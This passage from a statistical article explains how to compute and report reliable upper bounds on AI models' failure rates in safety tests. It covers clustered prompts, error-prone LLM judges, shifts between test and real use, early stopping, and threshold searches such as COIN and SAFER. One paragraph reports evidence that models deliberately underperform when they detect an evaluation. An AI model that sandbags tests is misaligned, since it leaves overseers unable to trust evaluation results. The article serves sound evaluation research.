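Medical imaging has stricter reporting rules, since the US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals in applications for AI-based devices. André and colleagues tested interval methods on real images, using 12 tasks where a model classifies an image and 12 where it outlines a structure, with 19 trained models for each kind. Across the 456 combinations, the number of cases needed for reliable intervals ranged from a few dozen to several thousand, depending on the performance measure, how it was averaged and the type of task. Most of these measures are not simple pass/fail rates, so the results don't rank Wilson against Clopper-Pearson for a failure count, but they do make any general rule such as "30 cases are enough" hard to defend. The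 researchers also put an interval's reliability before its narrowness, which suits a safety test.

### Choosing a bound

The choice of method matters most when a decision depends on the bound. Suppose a laboratory will release a model only if the upper bound on its failure rate from 100 trials is at most 6%. Clopper-Pearson allows one failure, Wilson two and Wald three. A model whose true failure rate is exactly at the 6% limit passes 1.5% of the time under Clopper-Pearson, 5.7% under Wilson and 14.3% under Wald. Clopper-Pearson also rejects good models more often. A model that fails only 2% of the time passes 40% of the time under Clopper-Pearson and 68% under Wilson. Part of that difference is avoidable, because a limit of 6.2% would have allowed two failures under Clopper-Pearson as well. The laboratory should therefore choose the limit and the number of trials together, before testing.

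An evaluator should use the exact bound if she expects few failures, the true failure rate must not exceed a set limit, and approving a bad model would be much worse than holding back a good one. The case for the exact bound is stronger when there are few trials, but it still applies with many trials if there are ten or fewer failures. She should also use it when others, such as a regulator or a customer, have to rely on the number without knowing how typical the model is.

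Wilson and Jeffreys intervals are better for describing a rate that could be wrong in either direction, such as a model's accuracy on an ordinary benchmark, especially when there are dozens of failures and dozens of passes. They are also better for charts that show many rates, where readers need average coverage and wider intervals make the chart harder to read. Comparing two models requires an interval on the difference between their rates, which none of these methods provides. With hundreds of failures, the choice among the binomial methods hardly matters, and Wald is acceptable if a simple formula is useful. There is no reason to use Hoeffding's bound in a pass/fail test, because the exact bound gives the same guarantee and is never higher.

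## When the trials are not independent draws at one rate

The coverage proof assumes that every trial fails with the same probability R, that no trial affects another, and that the judge labels every result correctly. Tests of language models often break these assumptions. Prompts of unequal difficulty do almost no harm to the upper bound, but running each prompt ten times can make it nearly ten times too low. A judge that misses failures also makes the bound too low, multiplying it by the share of failures the judge catches.

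### Which failure rate the bound covers

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) send one fixed prompt to a model many times and compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance of a harmful answer. The assumptions hold almost perfectly because the prompt never changes and the model starts afresh each time. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. In their example, the model gave no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. But the interval applies only to that prompt at that temperature, so a bound of 0.1% for one request is compatible with a failure rate of 50% for a rewording of it.

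The evaluator in the running example draws 100 requests from a large pool and runs each one once. Her R is an average over the pool, so she can infer little from it about any single request. A true rate of 2% could mean that every request has a 2% chance of failing, or that 2% of the requests always fail and the rest never do.

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of prompts, can be either the whole target or a sample from something larger, a distinction NIST asks evaluators to draw. If it is the whole target and the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a full run reveals the failure rate exactly. Under the same assumptions, an evaluator who runs a random 100 of 500 prompts and sees no failures can conclude at δ = 0.05 that at most 13 of the 500 would fail, or 2.6%, because with 14 failing prompts the probability of seeing no failures would be only 4.2%. The Clopper-Pearson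 bound of 2.95% is still valid, but it doesn't account for her having already seen a fifth of the benchmark.

The bound extends to a wider population only if the benchmark's prompts are a random sample of that population. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that benchmark prompts usually come from a modest number of templates and families of paraphrases rather than from random sampling.

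Kaur also gives an example where a reader can't tell which rate a published count belongs to. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reports a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 held-out prompts. Taking prompts as the trials, the two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response matters more to users, because they receive individual responses. If the 4 prompts were all those with any harmful response, 3.09% would also be an upper limit on the rate per response, since the chance that a single response is harmful can't exceed the chance that at least one of five is. If the testers averaged the five responses before judging, the count could miss other harmful responses.

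### Prompts with different failure rates

When an evaluator draws prompts at random and runs each one once, the number of failures is binomial however much the prompts differ, and she doesn't need to know which ones are hard. Each trial independently draws a prompt and then an answer from the model, so every trial has the same overall probability of failure, the average rate R.

With a fixed list of prompts, this argument is no longer available. Let $r_i$ be the failure rate of prompt i and $\bar r$ the average over the list, and suppose that the answers are independent. The number of failures is then not binomial, but the bound for a clean test remains valid for $\bar r$. The probability that all n prompts pass is the product of the pass rates $1-r_i$. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the nth root of a product of non-negative numbers is at most their average, so

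$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i) \le (1-\bar r)^n.$$

If $\bar r$ is above the zero-failure bound, the right-hand side is below δ, so the probability of a clean test is also below δ, as the proof requires. For example, 100 prompts can have an average failure rate of 3% in several ways. If every prompt fails 3% of the time, a clean test has a probability of 4.8%. If half the prompts never fail and the other half fail 6% of the time, the probability is 4.5%. If three prompts always fail and the rest never do, a clean test is impossible.

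For higher counts we need a theorem from 1956. Hoeffding, in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials*, starts from the known fact that for a given average, the count varies most when all the rates are equal. His theorem makes a similar statement about the tails of the distribution. For low counts it says that

$$\Pr(K \le c) \le \sum_{j=0}^{c}\binom{n}{j}\bar r^{\,j}(1-\bar r)^{n-j} \qquad \text{if } c \le n\bar r - 1.$$

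The condition requires c to be at least one below the expected number of failures, and the inequality can fail without it. If two of 100 prompts always fail and the others never do, every test has exactly two failures. The probability of at most two failures is then 100%, but the binomial formula with the average failure rate of 2% gives 67.7%.

This does not invalidate the upper bound, because the proof only needs the inequality at average rates above the bound, where the observed count is far below its expected value. For two failures in 100 trials, the bound is 6.16%, so at any higher average rate the expected number of failures is above six, and the condition requires only three. Mattner and Tasto (2014) prove in *Confidence intervals for average success probabilities* that at confidence levels of 75% or more, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is valid for the average rate at every count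 up to n − 2.

The exception is a test in which all trials but one fail. The valid bound for 99 failures in 100 is 99.950%, and Clopper-Pearson gives 99.949%, a negligible difference. For the lower bound, the exception is a test with exactly one failure. Suppose one prompt fails just under 5.13% of the time and the other 99 never fail. The average is just under 0.0513%, which is the Clopper-Pearson lower bound for one failure in 100, so the bound is too high in nearly 5.13% of tests. Reducing it to 0.0500% restores the guarantee. Mattner and Tasto name several papers that overlooked this exception and trace the mistake to an unclear remark in Hoeffding's paper. The two-sided 95% interval has no such exception. *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability* (Bancal and Sekatski, 2022) gives a formula for the best possible one-sided bound at every confidence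 level, including those below 75%.

Unequal failure rates therefore cause no serious problem for the evaluator. But the result depends on the answers being independent, and for a fixed list it applies only to the average failure rate over that list.

### Repeated and related prompts

Suppose an evaluator draws 100 prompts at random, runs each 10 times, and sees no failures. If she counts 1,000 trials, the bound is 0.30%. But if every prompt either always passes or always fails, the last nine runs of each prompt only repeat the first result, so she has 100 trials and the bound should be 2.95%.

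The damage to coverage is just as large. Suppose R is 2% and each prompt either always passes or always fails. If one of the 100 prompts fails, there are 10 failures in 1,000 answers and the bound is 1.7%, which is below R. The bound is also below R if no prompt fails. A sample contains at most one failing prompt 40% of the time, so the bound is too low that often, although the evaluator asked for at most 5%.

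Most tests lie somewhere between full repetition and full independence. Survey statisticians measure the position by the intraclass correlation, ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* defines it as the share of the total variance that lies between clusters, where a cluster here is a prompt with all its answers. If a cluster has m answers, the variance of its number of failures is the sum of m variances, each R(1 − R), and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρR(1 − R):

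$$mR(1-R)\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, the number by which clustering multiplies the variance. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the effective sample size. When clusters differ in size, the average size is a reasonable substitute for m.

Measured values of ρ vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. The correlation was 0.258 and the design effect 5.90, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. When clusters are large, even a tiny correlation can matter. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) treated the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro, a question-answering benchmark, as clusters of about 859 questions each. For the difference in score between two models, the median correlation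 over nine pairs of models was only 0.001, which still gives a design effect of 1.9. The highest correlation was 0.036, which gives a design effect of about 32. Neither study measured dangerous behaviour, so an evaluator shouldn't assume their values apply to a safety test.

### An effective-sample-size bound

Korn and Graubard (1998), in *Confidence intervals for proportions with small expected number of positive counts*, adapted the exact method to survey data by putting the effective sample size into the binomial formula. With D for the design effect, set n* = n/D and k* = k/D, so that the estimated rate stays the same, and compute

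$$U = \text{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\ k^*+1,\ n^*-k^*).$$

The beta distribution's parameters can be fractional, so the formula works even when n* is 526.3. With no failures in 100 prompts with 10 answers each, it gives the following bounds.

| Correlation between answers to one prompt | Effective number of trials | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.258 | 301 | 0.99% |
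| 0.5 | 182 | 1.63% |
| 1 | 100 | 2.95% |

Between the two extremes, this bound is no longer exact, because the design effect describes a variance, while the coverage proof needs the probability of a low count. Korn and Graubard checked the coverage with a limited set of simulations. Kaur objects that Clopper-Pearson is defined only for a whole number of independent trials, and recommends reporting the exact interval on the nominal count next to one from a model of the dependence, such as the beta-binomial. In that model, each prompt's failure rate is drawn from a beta distribution. Kaur is right about the coverage guarantee, but clustering makes the upper bound from the nominal count too low, so that interval shouldn't be the main result.

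With ρ = 0.1, the beta-binomial model gives a bound of 0.43% for the clean test, compared with 0.57% from the effective sample size. The effective sample size is conservative here, because even the least favourable mix of prompt rates with that correlation gives a bound of only 0.46%, provided the ten answers to a prompt are independent once its rate is fixed.

ρ is hard to estimate when there are few failures. A test with no failures has no variance from which to estimate it, so the evaluator has to guess ρ or take it from another model or behaviour, and this is when the bound depends on ρ most. After two or three failures she can calculate an estimate, but it is very unreliable.

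Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) prove in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that, for systems made of several AI agents, more data doesn't correct a wrong model of the dependence. If the fitted model has the wrong form, its error doesn't shrink as the sample grows, but the interval around its estimate does. Past some sample size the interval excludes the true value, and its coverage falls towards zero.

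### Repairs that keep the guarantee

The simplest way to keep the bound exact is to score only one answer per prompt. The evaluator either runs each prompt once or decides before the test to count only the first answer. If 100 randomly drawn prompts produce no failures, the bound is 2.95%, and it requires no assumption about how answers to the same prompt are related.

If she has collected ten answers to each prompt, she can count a prompt as failed when any of its answers fails. The prompts are independent draws, so Clopper-Pearson gives an exact bound on the chance that a prompt produces at least one failure in ten answers. That chance is at least the failure rate of a single answer, so the bound also covers R. However, the bound becomes loose once failures appear. If two of the prompts fail once each, only 2 of the 1,000 answers have failed, but the bound is 6.16%.

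Gaffke's interval, mentioned earlier for severity scores, makes better use of such data, because each prompt's share of failed answers is also a score between 0 and 1. For 98 prompts with a share of 0 and two with a share of 0.1, its one-sided 95% bound is 3.16%. The bound that treats all 1,000 answers as independent would be 0.63%, and Korn and Graubard's would be about 1.3% if ρ were 0.258. Gaffke's bound is higher than Korn and Graubard's because it does not require knowing ρ.

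It is much better to avoid the problem when designing the test. Running 1,000 different prompts once each takes about as much compute as running 100 prompts ten times each, and if none of the 1,000 fails, the exact bound is 0.30%. Repeated answers are useful for other purposes, such as measuring how much the model's answers to a given prompt vary, but they are a poor way to lower the bound.

Rewordings form clusters as well. The first section mentioned an evaluator who writes 20 requests and rewords each one five times. If all 100 trials pass, she might report an upper bound of 2.95%. Treating each original request as one trial gives 13.9%, and even that is valid only if the 20 requests are random draws from the population she cares about. Few AI developers publish what readers would need to check this. Kaur looked at nine public documents from developers of the most advanced models and found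 that none reported how strongly the results within a test depended on each other.

### Independence between runs and between agents

An agent can carry information from one run to the next through files, memory or the state of its environment. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) prevents this in its tests of trained control policies by resetting the simulator to a new random state and drawing new sensor and actuator noise for each episode. An episode may contain hundreds of steps that depend on each other, but this doesn't make the trials dependent, because each episode counts as one trial with one result.

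The same applies to human attackers. Kaur considers an expert who tries a hundred prompts on a model, choosing each one based on the last answer. Together, those prompts count as one trial. A second trial would start from scratch with another operator, or at least with nothing carried over. If none of ten such campaigns succeeds, the upper bound on the chance that a campaign succeeds is 26%, however many prompts each one used.

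Multiplying failure rates also assumes independence, and that assumption can be wrong. Suppose one agent writes code, a second agent reviews it, and each fails on 2% of tasks. If they failed independently, both would fail on 0.04% of tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 missions with a chain of two agents and scored the results by fixed rules. When the agents shared a model, both failed in 90% of the missions where at least one did. With that overlap, two agents that each fail on 2% of tasks would fail together on 1.9% of them, and the reviewer would add almost nothing. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap significantly. To keep the bound exact, an evaluator can treat the whole chain as the system under test and count a trial as a failure when the chain fails.

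### Judges that make mistakes

Evaluators often use a second language model as a judge when there are too many answers for people to read. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a true failure. Its specificity, t, is the probability that it passes an answer that is not a failure. (Some papers count correct answers as the positive cases, which swaps the two names.) *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that the raw rate from such a judge is generally biased, and that most evaluations report it anyway without a confidence interval.

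A trial ends with a flag in one of two ways. Either the answer fails and the judge catches it, with probability sR, or the answer passes and the judge raises a false alarm, with probability (1 − t)(1 − R). The flagged rate F is the sum:

$$F = sR + (1-t)(1-R) = (1-t) + (s+t-1)R.$$

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation to convert a limit on the true failure rate R into a limit on the flagged rate F. If the judge flags 80% of failures and 2% of passes, a limit of 1% on R becomes a limit of 2.78% on F.

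If the trials are independent, the flags are too, so Clopper-Pearson gives an exact upper bound on F. As long as s + t is above 1, F rises with R, and solving for R turns this into an upper bound on the true rate:

$$U_R = \frac{U_F-(1-t)}{s+t-1}.$$

If the judge misses 20% of failures and raises no false alarms, the upper bound on R is U_F/0.8. With no flags in 1,000 trials, the upper bound is 0.299% for F and 0.37% for R. An evaluator who trusted the judge completely would report 0.30%.

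For an upper bound, she needs to know only the sensitivity, s. False alarms can only add flags, so R is never more than F/s, whatever the specificity. Assuming no false alarms is therefore always safe, though it may make the bound looser than necessary. For two flags in 100 with s = 0.8, the bound is 7.7% under that assumption, and 6.5% if she knows that the judge wrongly flags 1% of passes.

When failures are rare, most flags may be false alarms. With R = 0.1%, s = 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, only about one flag in 13 is a real failure. A person can usually check all the flagged answers. If that person makes no mistakes, this removes the false alarms but leaves s unchanged, because the failures that the judge didn't flag are still missed.

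### Estimating the judge's accuracy

The evaluator rarely knows s and has to estimate it from failures that people have labelled. She then has two bounds that could be wrong, and she divides the error level between them before the test. She uses part of δ for the upper bound on the flagged rate and the rest for a lower bound on the sensitivity, $L_s$. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So with probability at least 1 − δ both bounds hold, and then

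$$R \le \frac{F}{s} \le \frac{U_F}{L_s}.$$

Suppose the judge flags 160 of 200 known failures and then none of 1,000 test answers. With a 2.5% error probability for each bound, the sensitivity is at least 73.8% and the flagged rate is at most 0.368%, so R is at most 0.50%. Splitting the error probability unequally, with 4% for the flagged rate and 1% for the sensitivity, lowers the bound to 0.44%. If she knew that the sensitivity was 80%, the bound would be 0.37%.

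In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) apply Clopper-Pearson to a judge that blocks malicious requests. They use a held-out set of labelled attacks to bound the share of attacks the judge misses, and they divide the error level among several statements that must all be true. Their proof assumes that the labelled attacks are independent draws from the same distribution as future attacks.

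That assumption is hard to satisfy because a safe model produces few failures, so the labelled ones usually come from other models or from people who wrote them on purpose. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates depend on what it reads, so in general they cannot be carried over from one agent to another. Its protocol has not yet been tested with live judges, but the basic point doesn't depend on that test. If a judge catches 80% of crude failures but only half of the subtle ones that a well-trained model produces, then zero flags in 1,000 trials gives an upper bound on R of 0.60%. An evaluator who used the 80% figure would report 0.37% and could not detect the mistake from the flags.

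Asking the judge several times doesn't help much either, because it tends to repeat its mistakes on the same answer. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings of each item with each of 21 combinations of model and prompt. The ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. More ratings can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same item, and that limit was 1.99 for the model with the least correlated ratings.

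*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a likelihood model that includes limits on the judge's error rates. This reduces the variance of the estimated failure rate when human labels are scarce, but adds a small bias. The method is useful for estimating a rate, but it doesn't give an exact bound.

An evaluator can avoid the judge's error rates completely by having people label a random sample of the trials, including those the judge did not flag. If they label 200 of the 1,000 and find no failures, Clopper-Pearson gives an upper bound of 1.49%, assuming only that their labels are correct. That is four times the 0.37% bound that relied on a sensitivity of 80%. The evaluator has to decide whether she trusts that sensitivity enough to report the lower bound.

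### Different conditions in use

Even if the trials are independent and every label is correct, the bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur gives a short proof that nothing more follows without a further assumption. If a model fails only on a kind of request that almost never appears in the test but makes up almost all of real use, the test will almost certainly show no failures, and the model will fail nearly all the time in use. A larger sample from the same test population doesn't change this.

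The difference between test and use can be large. Kaur compared two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. On a scale where identical texts score 1, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and less than 0.06 to the real queries. Kaur acknowledges that the comparison is limited because the real queries are mostly ordinary, while the benchmark prompts are meant to resemble attacks. It is unknown whether they do, because there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

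An evaluator can sometimes state the missing assumption as a number. If no kind of request is more than five times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most five times R. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the bound then rises from 0.30% to 1.5%. If instead 1% of real requests are of kinds that the test never included, and the rest come in the same proportions as in the test, the worst case is that the model fails on all of the new kinds, and the bound is 1.3%. Either calculation keeps the exact guarantee if its assumption is true. Most of the uncertainty then lies in the five or the 1%, which can't be estimated from the test.

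GS and colleagues vary the conditions inside the test instead. They run a control policy under many levels of sensor and actuator noise, compute a separate bound for each level, and accept the policy only where the bound is low enough. This describes much better where the policy can be trusted, but each bound still applies to the kind of noise that the simulator generates. (Computing many bounds and keeping the good ones also uses up error level, a problem that the next section takes up.)

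Attackers make the average failure rate more misleading than a change in the proportions of requests does, because they look for the requests that fail. An average failure rate of 0.30% over 1,000 prompts is compatible with three prompts that fail every time. An attacker who finds one of them can reuse it with a failure rate of 100%. The average is the right number for estimating how often ordinary users will meet a failure, but it is of little use for estimating how often the most determined users will.

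The model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation. R is then the failure rate of a model that has recognized a test, and an exact bound on R can be unrelated to the failure rate in use. None of the corrections above applies, because the trials contain no examples of how the model behaves in use. More trials would only lower the bound on the wrong rate. The evaluator needs other evidence, such as tests that the model can't tell from real use or records of what it does after release.

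## Stopping early and choosing a system by its bound

The Clopper-Pearson guarantee applies to one test of one system, with the system and the number of trials both fixed before the evaluator sees any results. An evaluator can easily break these conditions without noticing, by stopping as soon as the bound is low enough or by testing twenty versions of a model and reporting the bound for the best one. Each bound on its own has at most a 5% chance of being too low, but the chance that the reported one is too low can be much higher.

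### Stopping when the bound looks good

Suppose a laboratory wants to show that a model's failure rate is at most 5%. At δ = 0.05 it can do this with no failures in 59 trials, which gives a bound of 4.95%, or with at most one failure in 93 trials, which gives a bound just under 5%. The laboratory runs the 59 trials first. If it sees a failure, it runs another 34 to try to meet the second standard.

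Take R to be 5%, or a hair above it, so that the claim is false. The model can pass at the first stage, with no failures in 59 trials:

$$0.95^{59} = 4.85\%.$$

It can also pass at the second stage, with exactly one failure in the first 59 trials and none in the next 34:

$$59 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{58} \times 0.95^{34} = 2.63\%.$$

The total chance of a false pass is 7.5%, although either test alone would have kept it below 5%. If she adds a third stage, in which the model passes with at most two failures in 124 trials, the total rises to 9.3%. An evaluator who continues forever will eventually pass a model whose rate is exactly 5%. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the estimated rate will keep dipping below 5% by more than the bound's margin.

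Stopping early leaves the bound valid if the reason is unrelated to the results. For example, if the budget runs out after 80 trials, the bound for 80 trials is valid. An evaluator can also safely stop early to reject a model. If the plan was to run 93 trials and allow one failure, the evaluator can stop at the second failure, because the model can no longer pass.

Some stopping rules make the usual bound higher than it needs to be. Suppose she planned to continue until the second failure, and it came at trial 100. A result is at least as good as hers if the first 99 trials had at most one failure. The exact bound is therefore the one for 1 failure in 99, which is 4.70%. The usual bound for 2 failures in 100, 6.16%, is still valid but looser.

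Many Bayesians find it absurd that the same 2 failures in 100 give different bounds depending on when the evaluator had planned to stop. If she used a prior, her posterior would be the same either way. That is an attraction of the Bayesian approach, but it doesn't restore the coverage guarantee, because a Bayesian who stops when her posterior looks good will also pass a model with R just above 5% too often.

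### Planning the looks in advance

The simplest fix is to divide δ among the planned looks. With two looks at 2.5% each, the model passes with no failures in 72 trials or at most one in 110. The chance of a false pass is at most the sum of the two shares, 5%. At R = 5% it is 3.8%, because a model that passes at one look often passes at the other.

Since the evaluator has fixed both looks, she can calculate the total chance of a false pass exactly and use most of the remaining error allowance. If she passes the model after no failures in 67 trials or at most one in 104, the chance of a false pass is 4.9%.

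She can also plan for an unlimited number of looks by giving the j-th look an error level of δ/(j(j+1)). The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the total never exceeds δ. But the shares shrink quickly, and with δ = 5% the tenth look gets only 0.045%.

### A bound that is valid at every stopping time

A confidence sequence gives a bound after every trial, and the probability that any of these bounds is below R is at most δ. The evaluator can therefore check the bound whenever she likes and stop testing for any reason.

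One way to construct it is to keep a running score. Suppose she wants to show that R is at most 5% and expects it to be around 1%. The score starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a 1% failure rate divided by its probability at a 5% rate. The model passes if the score reaches 20.

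If R is 5%, the average multiplier is

$$0.95 \times \frac{0.99}{0.95} + 0.05 \times \frac{0.01}{0.05} = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1,$$

and if R is higher, the average is below 1. The expected score therefore never rises above its starting value of 1, whatever rule the evaluator uses to stop. Suppose she stops as soon as the score reaches 20, or at some distant deadline if it never does. The score can't be negative, so its expected value when she stops is at least 20 times the probability of having reached 20. That product is at most 1, so the probability is at most 1/20. Moving the deadline further away doesn't change the limit. This is Ville's inequality.

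| Failures so far | Trials needed in one planned test | Trials needed when checking after every trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

Using the right-hand column takes about a quarter more trials. That is only slightly more than the plan with two equal looks, which needed 72 and 110, and it lets the evaluator look as often as she wants.

She can get an upper bound for R, and not just a verdict on 5%, by keeping a separate score for every candidate rate. The bound is the highest rate whose score is still below 20. Each score compares its candidate rate with a lower one, and a simple choice is to average over all lower rates with equal weight. After 100 trials, this gives a bound of 4.4% for no failures and 8.5% for two, which is 40% to 50% higher than the 2.95% and 6.16% from a test of fixed size. The higher bound seems acceptable when trials are expensive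 and an early stop would save many of them, or when results keep arriving after release and nobody can say in advance how many there will be. It's better to fix n for a test that takes an afternoon.

### Choosing among candidates

Testing several systems gives an evaluator several chances of a false pass. Suppose she tests 20 candidates on separate trials, and every one has a failure rate just above the limit. Each passes at most 5% of the time, but the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If she releases whichever candidate passed, she therefore has up to a 64% chance of releasing an unsafe system.

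The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of candidates, which here gives 0.05/20, or 0.25% each. Adding these probabilities as before shows that the chance of any false pass is at most 5%. The candidates don't have to be independent, so she can run all of them on the same prompts. The corrected bound is 9.7% instead of 6.16% for 2 failures in 100, and 5.8% instead of 2.95% for no failures.

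After a test with no failures, correcting for 20 candidates raises the bound about as much as halving the number of trials, because each candidate's share of the 0.05 error probability is 0.0025, which is 0.05 squared. With 400 candidates, the share is 0.05 cubed, and the evaluator needs about three times as many trials as for a single candidate. The number of extra trials grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it is rarely a good reason to leave out the correction.

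Alternatively, she can use the first trials only to choose a candidate and then test that candidate on fresh data. The choice can't depend on the new results, so this is again one test of one system, and she can use the whole δ. With no failures in 100 new trials, the bound is 2.95%. If she has already run 2,000 trials to compare 20 candidates, another 100 adds only 5%. But she can use the whole δ for only one such test. If the winner doesn't pass and she gives the runner-up its own fresh test at the full δ, the chance of a false pass rises to as much as 9.75%.

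### Testing in a fixed order

Often the candidates are settings of one system, and the evaluator knows roughly which are the safest. A filter can be stricter or more lenient, for example. She can then use the whole δ for every test, on the same data, if she follows a fixed order:

1. Before seeing the results, she lists the settings, normally from the safest to the least safe.
2. She tests them in that order, each at error level δ.
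3. She stops at the first setting that doesn't pass and uses the last one that did.

The probability that she passes any unsafe setting is at most δ. A setting is unsafe if its true failure rate exceeds the limit. If no setting is unsafe, this probability is zero. Otherwise, let j be the first unsafe setting on her list. She doesn't know which setting j is, but the true rates and the order of the list determine it before the test. She can reach a later setting only by passing every earlier one, so she can't pass any unsafe setting without passing j. Passing j requires its bound to be below its true rate, which happens with probability at most δ.

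The proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent or that the failure rate rises along the list. If the order is poor, an unsafe setting may come early and stop the search before it reaches good ones, but the guarantee still holds. She must not skip a setting that didn't pass and try the next. This rule would suit the tests of control policies by GS and colleagues, which compute a bound at each of many noise levels, because the levels have an obvious order from least to most noise.

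### COIN's threshold search

COIN gives each of a language model's answers an uncertainty score and shows only those that score at or below a threshold. A higher threshold shows more answers but usually lets through more errors. Wang and colleagues set aside questions with known answers, compute the Clopper-Pearson bound on the error rate of the shown answers at each threshold, and look for a high threshold whose bound is no higher than the target error rate.

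COIN's formula for the threshold is a fixed-order rule: a threshold qualifies only if it and every lower threshold pass. Its implementation section instead describes choosing the largest threshold that passes, even if a lower one fails. The two versions can give different error rates. Suppose 59 answers are shown at a low threshold and 93 at a higher one, including the same 59, and the true error rate is just above a 5% target at both. Under the formula, a false pass requires no errors among the 59, which happens 4.8% of the time. Under the other version, a false pass can also occur with one error among the 93, which raises the chance to 7.5%, the same as for the evaluator who stopped early.

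Wang and colleagues say that their construction avoids the need for a Bonferroni correction. This is true of the formula, but the proof in their appendix covers only one threshold at a time. They also rely on the true error rate typically rising with the threshold. This assumption is unnecessary for the fixed-order proof and doesn't help the other version, in which each threshold above the safe range still has its own chance of falsely passing.

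If the search starts at a threshold so strict that only one answer is shown, the bound is 95% even if that answer is correct, so the search would stop immediately. The evaluator therefore needs to start at a threshold that shows enough answers, and to choose it without looking at which calibration answers were wrong, for example by using separate data.

### What COIN's experiments found

The experiments used 10,956 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA, 2,000 open trivia questions from TriviaQA and the 218 image questions of MMVet. Five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered the text questions, and five vision-language models answered the image questions. For multiple choice, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options. For open questions, it was based on how much ten sampled answers differed in meaning. Wang and colleagues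 set δ to 0.05 and split each dataset at random into calibration and test halves 100 times.

The average test error stayed below the target for every model, even when only a tenth of the data was used for calibration. It was just below the target with Clopper-Pearson and further below with Hoeffding's looser bound. The paper also reports "power", the share of the model's correct answers that the user gets to see. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on CommonsenseQA and a target of 15%, COIN showed 85% of the correct answers. Conformal alignment, an earlier method that trains a separate model to predict which answers are right, showed 49%.

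Hoeffding's bound is never below the Clopper-Pearson bound, so any threshold that passes with Hoeffding also passes with Clopper-Pearson. On the same split, the Hoeffding variant therefore can't show more correct answers. The results for the Vicuna model with a 25% target seem to contradict this, with a power of 0.92 for the Hoeffding variant and 0.79 for Clopper-Pearson.

This seems to be because Wang and colleagues record a run's power as zero if its test error exceeds the target. Each zero lowers the average over 100 runs by at most 0.01, so if both variants used the same splits, Clopper-Pearson must have had at least about 13 zeros.

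That many zeros wouldn't contradict the 5% guarantee, which applies to the true error rate and not to the error rate in one test half. At a fixed threshold that only just passes, the calibration error rate is about 1.645 standard errors below the target. If the same number of answers is shown in the test half, the difference between the two error rates has a standard deviation of √2 standard errors, so the test error rate exceeds the target about 12% of the time. With 5,000 shown answers and error rates near 25%, Hoeffding's larger margin reduces this to about 2%. The higher score therefore reflects a safety margin against noise in the test half. It doesn't mean that a looser bound lets users see more correct answers, although the paper suggests this when it credits the choice of bound with improving power.

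### SAFER's search for a sampling budget

SAFER draws several answers to each question and counts a failure if none of them is acceptable. It looks for the smallest sampling budget (the number of answers drawn per question) that keeps the Clopper-Pearson bound on the failure rate within the target. If the bound exceeds the target even at the largest permitted budget, the method abstains.

Choosing the smallest passing budget is safe here, even though it resembles picking whichever test came out well. The first six answers to a question include the first five, so raising the budget can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse. The failure count can therefore only fall or stay level as the budget grows, and so can the bound, because the number of calibration questions is the same at every budget. If a budget of five passes, so do all larger ones. A fixed-order search that started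 at the largest budget and worked down would choose the same budget, so its proof applies and δ does not need to be divided.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, describe the same kind of threshold search, applied to a method that returns a set of possible answers. Raising their threshold removes answers from the set, so the number of missed correct answers can only rise, and they take the highest threshold whose exact binomial bound is low enough. In COIN, by contrast, a higher threshold changes both the number of shown answers and the number of errors, so the bound can rise and then fall.

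Wang and colleagues tested SAFER on three question-answering datasets with five open models. The test error after sampling stayed within the target in every case. TRON, an earlier method that assumes sampling can find an acceptable answer to every question, had a test error above 6% in one case where the target was 3%.

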